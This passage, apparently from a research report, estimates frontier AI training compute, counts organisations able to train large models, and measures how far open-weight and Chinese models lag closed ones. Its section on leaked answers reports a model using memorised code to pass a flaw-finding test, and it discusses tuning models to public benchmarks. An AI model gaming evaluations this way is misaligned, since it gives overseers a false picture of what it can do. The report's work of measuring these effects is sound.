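A developer may also use another model to write training text. Generating ten trillion tokens with a model that has a trillion active parameters would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's entire training. Estimates for the same model can differ considerably depending on whether they include this computation. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if the developer could reuse the synthetic text for other models. The European Union's guidelines include the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

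Distillation hides even more of the computing power behind a model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^25. The smaller model's final run needs fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, but the large model needed almost 100,000. An organisation with 10,000 chips could repeat the second step only if it had access to a comparable large model, perhaps by paying to use a rival's. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason. Developers seldom reveal whether they used a larger model in training, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained without one.

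The largest omission is probably the computing power used for research. Before a long training run, a company does many smaller ones to find out which methods work, and some of its large runs fail or disappoint. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A company that cuts back on experiments may get worse results later. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok, its main model. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller competitors.

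By a rough calculation, a final training run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 32,000 H100-equivalents for a quarter of the year. If that run makes up a tenth of the company's research and training compute for the year, the company needs about 79,000 H100-equivalents all year. If it also uses 44% of its chips to serve customers, an estimate Transformer cites for OpenAI, it needs about 140,000, more than four times as many as the final run uses.

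The tenth is an assumption. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and included a snapshot of its own allocation. If other companies did the same, analysts could replace the assumption with data. The right share also differs between leaders and followers. An organisation trying to match an existing model already knows the result is possible and can read about some of the methods, so it can skip many of the experiments the first developer had to run.

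## Counting the organisations that have enough computing power

An analyst can count the organisations able to train a model of a given size by listing the developers of models that have already reached that size, or by estimating how many chips each organisation has and what it could train with them. The two methods can give very different counts. At 10^26 FLOP, published estimates for models known by mid-2025 include only two developers' models at that size, but at least five organisations had enough chips to train one by the end of that year.

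### Counting models

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its researchers searched the leading benchmarks, the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and recent releases from companies with many chips. They found another 22 models that probably took less compute but were too close to the threshold to rule out.

Only twelve developers made the 33 models. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai made two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. There may be fewer than twelve current competitors, because a developer stays on the list however long ago it trained its model. Some of the 33 models may also share a training run. Epoch tried not to count variants of one model separately, but it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3, which the company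 may have built on another model on the list.

Epoch's estimates put only two models on its list above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch called the Claude figure speculative, and it looks more doubtful now that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Epoch gave no figure for eight of the models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of those could also be above 10^26. The list does not include Grok 4, whose training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest known to Epoch.

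A count like this includes only publicly known models. The charts Kaplan published in December 2026 show three Anthropic models, dated August, September and November, that the company had not released. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Leaving these models out doesn't change the number of developers, since Anthropic is already on the list. But the count would miss any developer that had never announced a large model, which might be true of a government laboratory or a company that trains models only for its own products.

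### Forecasts of the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

They start from the total computing power used for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

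In those years, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much computing power in total as the range below it, so each contained about the same number of models. Suppose that 15 new models a year fall into each range. While the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, 15 models a year exceed 10^25. Once the largest run reaches 10^27, 30 a year do. The number above a fixed threshold therefore rises every year, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run hardly changes. Kumar and Manning's median estimates of the number within a factor of ten are 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

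Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It separately projects how many notable models developers will publish each year. It then draws that many models from the historical distribution of sizes, measured relative to the largest run.

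The result depends heavily on the scenario. In this table, a model is "near the largest run" if it used more than a tenth of that run's compute.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
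| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The two forecasts are not independent, since both use Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller models. In 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. By 2030 a 10^26 FLOP model may be as ordinary as a 10^23 FLOP model was in 2025, in which case the true number would be higher than the forecast.

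So far, though, the forecasts for 10^26 look too high. In Epoch's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, that would give about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, eight times the largest known run. Companies may have stopped revealing their largest runs, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some got better models without making the runs much bigger.

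Kumar and Manning's method also gives a rough limit on the number of organisations. If the largest run takes half of all the computing power that goes into released models in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the 2020 total and Google's Minerva for 15% of the 2022 total, which gives limits of two and six developers. But these limits cover only the computing power that developers spent on released models, and a company might have had much more that it was using for other purposes.

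### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five US labs had for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The table compares this with what each company owned, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Organisation | Owned | Available to its AI lab | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
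| Google | 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 7 | No estimate | – |
| Everyone else | About 5 | No estimate | – |

The last two rows come from subtraction. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of them. Amazon alone had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s, and probably rented more than half of those chips to Anthropic.

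Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the estimates for the labs vary in quality. OpenAI's is the most reliable of the large estimates. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch converted this to chips using Nvidia's annual sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips, close to the main estimate.

The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate that capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests that the memo may have overstated it. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million is plausible.

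The estimate for Google DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and gives DeepMind 46% of those, though the share could be anything from a third to two-thirds. Google uses the rest for cloud customers, advertising, search and other products. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because its systems for recommending posts and advertisements take perhaps half of its chips.

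Chinese developers are even harder to count, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats all Chinese companies as one group and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 105,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds trade data consistent with $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. That would buy 100,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $30,000 each, including the server.

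Governments probably hold much less computing power than companies. Companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, leaving a fifth for governments, universities and everyone else. This share is weak evidence of how much any single government holds, and a government can also rent chips.

### A worked count

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 32,000 H100-equivalents. If a company can devote a quarter of its fleet to one run, it needs about 130,000 in total. It would need about 13,000 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about 1.3 million for one of 10^27.

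A quarter is a reasonable share for a large lab. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that final runs use less than half of the research share. A lab's final runs together would then take less than a quarter of its computing power over a year, though one run could take more while it lasted. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, about 13% of the 248,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks its AI lab had at the end of 2024.

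At least 14 organisations have enough computing power for a **10^25 FLOP** training run, and the true number is probably much higher. All five US labs could do one easily, the seven other developers on Epoch's list have shown that they could, and Microsoft and Amazon have far more chips than a run requires. At $2 per H100-hour, renting the chips for a single run costs about $14 million, so thousands of companies could afford one.

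At **10^26 FLOP**, all five labs still qualify, since even SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had nearly five times the 130,000 chips required. Microsoft and Amazon would make seven if they were willing to set aside enough chips for their own models. Huawei is close to the threshold with Horinger alone. ByteDance and a few other Chinese developers may also qualify, so the total is probably between seven and twelve.

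On the median estimates, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had enough computing power for **10^27 FLOP** at the end of 2025. Anthropic was about 7% short, well within the margin of error. It has since added about 280,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre, and about 200,000 more at the Indiana campus, so it had passed the threshold by mid-2026. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at that point and was still short. Meta may well have passed the threshold during 2026, but Epoch has no estimate for it after 2025.

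No known training run has reached 10^27 FLOP, so the number of organisations capable of a run that large exceeds the number of developers with a public model at that scale by at least two or three.

### Changing the share and the run length

The count at 10^27 FLOP depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table gives the fleet needed, in H100-equivalents, and how many of the five US labs had a fleet that large at the end of 2025. The longer run lengths in the table are the limits on sensible run length from the previous section.

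| Length of run | One run takes 10% of the fleet | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.2 million: no labs | 1.3 million: 2 | 640,000: 4 |
| 5.7 months | 1.7 million: 1 | 670,000: 4 | 330,000: 5 |
| 8.6 months | 1.1 million: 3 | 440,000: 5 | 220,000: 5 |

Different defensible inputs can give any answer between zero and five. Some results are also very close to the threshold. SpaceXAI misses the 640,000 mark by 25,000, far less than the uncertainty in its estimate.

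All five labs pass in every cell for 10^26 FLOP, because even the most demanding case requires only 320,000 H100-equivalents. The assumptions do affect whether smaller developers pass. Reflection AI, a startup, rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so at the same price per chip Reflection would get about 46,000. Using 25% of them for a 90-day run would fall far short of 10^26 FLOP, but using 70% would be enough. A startup with few customers can use most of its chips to train one model, so applying the same 25% to everyone leaves out some smaller organisations that could train at this scale.

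The quality of a developer's methods matters as much as either assumption. If a rival's methods are a year behind Anthropic's and it therefore needs six times the compute, it would need a fleet of about 770,000 to match a 10^26 model. Four of the five labs had that many at the end of 2025.

### Rented chips and chips promised to customers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a list of owners would leave out both. Listing owners and renters together would count many chips twice. Counting each chip once, for the organisation that decides what runs on it, avoids both problems. Under this rule, Colossus 1 counts as Anthropic's from May 2026, although SpaceX still owns it. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent others from SpaceX starting in October.

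The rule also excludes chips that a cloud company uses to offer a lab's models to its own customers. Microsoft may use up to a quarter as many chips for OpenAI's models as OpenAI has itself, but OpenAI can't switch Microsoft's chips to training. Epoch's figure for Anthropic includes some such chips, perhaps 10% of the total. Without them, Anthropic had about 1.07 million chips at the end of 2025.

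Renting makes entering the field much easier. xAI trained Grok 2 (about 3 × 10^25 FLOP) on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, only a year after its founding. A 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 69 million H100-hours. That would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, or $310 million at the $4.50 implied by Google's deal with SpaceX. Many companies and most governments could pay either amount.

They might still struggle to find the chips. Large customers often sign five-year contracts, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened. The five labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running then. The labs had about 6 million, which left 10 million for everyone else, enough in theory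 for 77 fleets of 130,000. But most of those chips were already in use for recommendations, smaller models, image and video generation, or other work.

Owners that don't train large models, such as Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, are best left out of the count. They couldn't reassign most of their chips without breaking contracts, and they'd have to hire a team to build the model. But whoever rents their chips next could join the list. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. Both have their own AI labs, but Epoch considers those labs much less advanced than Google's or Meta's and doesn't know how many chips they use.

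A lab controls the chips that serve its customers, but it loses money if it reassigns them. If OpenAI kept the half of its fleet that served users in place and gave a quarter of the rest to one run, that run would have about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but a third fewer than 10^27 would need. A company that feared falling behind could also limit its customers' use for a few months to free more chips.

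### How many really compete

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and that three of them have gained little from it. In this account, OpenAI and Anthropic lead. Meta is the clearest case of spending without success, since it has never produced a leading general-purpose model, though its AI work has apparently improved its advertising.

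Labs spend billions of dollars, far more than the few hundred million that a final training run costs, because they also pay for everything around the run. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, only about $8 billion of it on computing power. The rest went on staff, data and other costs. Because using chips well also takes skill and data, the number of organisations with enough chips is closer to an upper limit on the number of serious competitors than to an estimate of it.

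An organisation that wants only to match an existing model faces a less strict limit. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Anthropic's disclosure brings dangerous models within reach of chip clusters too small for anyone to monitor. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figure of under 10^26 FLOP includes post-training, so no large hidden stage would raise the requirement. Vladimir Nesov replies that Mythos and Fable may still have used more. If so, the seven to twelve organisations that pass at 10^26 FLOP could, with equally good methods, have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but not necessarily the best.

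The number of organisations above a fixed level will keep growing as chip makers sell more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Over the same period, fewer organisations may be able to match the largest labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch offers this only as a simple illustration, and chip production may not allow it. If it happened, dozens of organisations might be able to train a 10^26 model while only two had enough computing power for the largest runs.

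## Measuring how long others take to match a result

Counting chips shows which organisations could match a leading model, but not how soon they would. The best guide to timing is how long others have taken to match earlier models. They took between seven months and two years to match GPT-3. In 2026, followers seem to take between three and ten months, depending on who is measuring and how.

### The models that followed GPT-3

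In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier reconstructed the history of GPT-3 and eight similar models. For each, he estimated when the developer finished it, how much compute it took, what the compute cost and how many people worked on it. He called a model GPT-3-like if it learned to predict text, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

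OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Seven months later, DeepMind had the first better model, Gopher. Meta was the first to let outside researchers download a model as good as GPT-3, releasing OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3 was published. OPT-175B was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had tried and failed to copy GPT-3 with free chips from CoreWeave.

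The seven months run from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. The public didn't see Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. But OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 by January 2020, so DeepMind finished training its model at least 11 months after OpenAI did.

Building OPT-175B took up little of the 23 months. Cottier estimated that the whole project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published it about four months after training ended. The project therefore did not start until about 16 months in. A long catch-up lag can mean that the work is hard or that nobody with the money had decided to do it yet.

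Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main barrier and skill the second. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project (range 3 to 81). He also thought that skill could partly make up for a smaller budget. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs could have copied GPT-3, because no others could train efficiently enough or make few enough mistakes. With $10 million, he thought about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models would have been enough.

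Waiting made it much cheaper to replicate GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, mostly because Meta had newer chips. OPT-175B cost less even though Epoch AI lists it at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.4 times as much as GPT-3.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they hadn't realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models would improve with size, until OpenAI published its results. Without OpenAI's papers, he guessed, another developer would have needed about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months, to either discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the biggest accelerator, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. An announcement can prompt other labs to start work on matching a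 result even if it reveals nothing about the method.

### Routes to a matching model

Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it was trained from scratch with the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on benchmarks. Few developers do this. Before OPT-175B, they usually caught up through incremental research, changing an existing method slightly to get something as good or better. Cottier left out leaks and theft because neither seemed to have played a part by then. Leaks, theft and distillation all matter more now that labs publish less.

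| Route | What the follower saves | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a published method | Most of the experiments | About as much as the original run |
| Independent research | Little, beyond knowing that the result is possible | A frontier-scale run, plus experiments |
| Leaked know-how | The experiments that the leak makes unnecessary | A frontier-scale run |
| Distillation | Much of the later training | Far less than the leader used, if the follower already has a strong base model |
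| Stolen weights | All of the training | None |

The first three routes need frontier-scale compute, although the amount falls as methods improve. Someone who steals weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, though that can still be substantial. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A thief gains the capability without being able to build it, so theft can shorten the catch-up lag without anyone reproducing the model.

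Distillation is the hardest route to assess. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives an investor's view, argues that distillation mainly shortens the last and most expensive stretch of development, from a strong base model to one near the frontier. Chinese labs would still need good researchers and a good pretrained model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that in July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress came from distillation.

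Chinese developers must be making up for their lack of chips in some way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026 after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they explain a factor of about 2.3 over that period. The remaining factor of five could come from distillation, unusually efficient training, tuning to the benchmarks or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch calls speculative.

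Followers can also buy some of what the leaders learned. Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic graders. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the leading US labs pay enormous sums for new environments and that followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. These purchases help followers much as leaked know-how does, but they are legal, and a crackdown on distillation would not stop them.

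### How far behind followers are now

Epoch AI's main estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the top open-weight model on the ECI and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

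That test is lenient, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress for closed models at 14 points a year. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long a follower took to catch up.

In October 2025 Epoch had found an average lag of three months and 7 points since January 2023. The gap seems to have widened slightly, although five months of data is little to compare with almost three years.

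Epoch found that Chinese models lagged US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This is much longer than the lag for open-weight models, even though most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The likely reason is that before mid-2024, Chinese developers were further behind and Meta, a US company, made many of the best open models.

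The Chinese lag may grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated in November 2026 that it could reach nine months. The US government had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The projection depends on how well the restrictions work.

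Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking ability than Epoch's general figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) uses an Epoch index built from security tests. On that index, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag in visual reasoning is similar, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture.

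Anthropic's own comparison gives a shorter lag for one hacking skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in late September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) had already discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the lag for this skill was at most four and a half months.

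The longest current estimate comes from a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, which measured the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew.

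The most recent measurement, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is one of the shortest lags. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

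| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Open and closed models, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
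| 17-benchmark analysis | Open and closed models, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months |
| Raschka | Best US open-weight model and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 5.8 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. For example, several organisations compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it level with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2.

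In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, each testing a specific skill, and on a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of the networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
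|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The developer's own figure is the most favorable. The lag was longer when the model had to plan and carry out a long attack than when it solved short problems. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, however, because it has fewer of them. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap in hacking ability had narrowed.

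**Leaked answers.** A model can do well on a test because it saw the material in training. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had drawn on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Leakage therefore raises the scores of both open and closed models, and it shrinks the measured gap only if open models benefit more.

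CAISI found some evidence that they do. It wrote its own software engineering test so that no developer could have trained on the answers, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6. This result contradicts Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 had passed Opus 4.7.

**Tuning to public tests.** A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark without having the answers, by building training tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. The model will then improve more on the benchmark than on ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, though Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose. Epoch warns that its four-month figure may be too low because of such tuning.

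Private tests reduce the problem but can err the other way, overstating the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. This may account for part of the eight-to-ten-month lag. For general ability, a lag of six months or slightly more seems a better working assumption than three or four.

**The choice of leader.** Cloutier and colleagues divide the field's history into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, the time is 4.8 months if the leader is Claude Opus 4.5 and six if it is GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

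This is consistent with Epoch's finding that the gap has widened slightly, because followers can get quicker at matching the first model of an era while the leaders move further ahead with newer models. By the time Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4.

A follower's lag drops when it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Raschka's figures for earlier models, such as 95 days for Kimi K3, were also measured on the day the weights came out. Epoch averages the lag over every day, which gives a larger number. For example, a follower that is always three months behind at release and releases a model every two months has an average lag of four months.

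The follower may also release its model before publishing the weights. @IT reports that the analyst firm RedMonk found developers are leaving more time between announcing an open model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. A lag measured to the date the weights come out can therefore include weeks in which customers were already using the model.

### Looking back and looking ahead

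All these measurements give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal only if the leader and follower improve at the same speed.

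If the follower is G points behind, the leader gains r points a year and the follower gains s, then:

backward-looking lag = G/r

forward-looking lag = G/s

If the follower trails by 8 points and the leader gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need 9.6 months to reach the leader's current score. A new chip shortage would immediately increase the time the follower needs to reach that score, but the backward-looking lag would hardly change until the follower's next few releases scored below expectations.

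Backward-looking figures also leave out every closed model that no open model has matched yet. On 3 December, no open model had matched Claude Fable 5.2, so its catch-up lag was unknown. Estimates of the typical disclosure lag have the same problem, because they leave out models that are still secret.

Forecasts of when the gap will close have a poor record so far. Dborin, in *Prediction*, expected an open-weight model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

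Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures that allow a similar forecast. It uses METR's measure of task length, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones and estimates that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The lag means that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). At those growth rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. The forecast deserves little weight, because a small error in either doubling time would move that date a great deal and because Mozilla campaigns for open models.

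### Adding the two lags

Release dates leave out the time each developer had its model to itself, as the example of GPT-5 and GLM-5.1 showed. If the leader held its model for three months before release, a follower that is four months behind by release date is seven months behind the private frontier if it released its own model at once, or six months behind if it waited a month.

Trailing labs probably hold models back for less time than leading labs do, since they have more to gain from a quick release, but few of them publish the dates needed to check this.

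The two lags can be added only if the first ends at the event that starts the second. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 175 days earlier. Anthropic's staff got the comparable Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5's release, so the total lag is 280 days, or just over nine months. Adding the 175 days to the 42 days between staff access and Anthropic's detailed account of Mythos would give only 217. That total omits the nine weeks between the account's publication in April and Fable 5's release in June.

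The table adds several of the catch-up lags above to three disclosure lags: the median for recent cases, the three months from the example, and the median for all cases counted from the end of training. It ignores the time followers hold their own models before releasing them.

| Catch-up lag between releases | Disclosure lag of 2.3 months | 3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026) | 5.4 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
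| 4 months (Epoch AI, lenient test) | 6.3 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 months (Epoch AI, stricter test) | 8.3 | 9 | 13 |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 11.3 | 12 | 16 |

The middle two rows of the first column, about six to eight months, are the most plausible estimates for general ability. The last column applies only if the leading labs go back to holding models before release for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4.

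How a change in the disclosure lag affects the catch-up lag depends on the follower's method. A developer that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the leader's model. If it needs four months from then and the leader waits six months to release, it ends up ten months behind. A developer doing independent research doesn't have to wait for the release. If it is seven months behind in private and the leader withholds its model for six, the public will see a lag of only one month, although the follower is no closer than before.

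## Correcting a forecast of AI progress for the lag

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend through models plotted by public release date. The disclosure lag always makes this trend late, but distorts its slope only if the lag is growing or shrinking.

### The formula

Let F(t) be the best capability that labs have at time t. Let L(t) be the disclosure lag, measured here as the age at time t of the newest capability the public knows about. The public then sees:

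P(t) = F(t − L(t))

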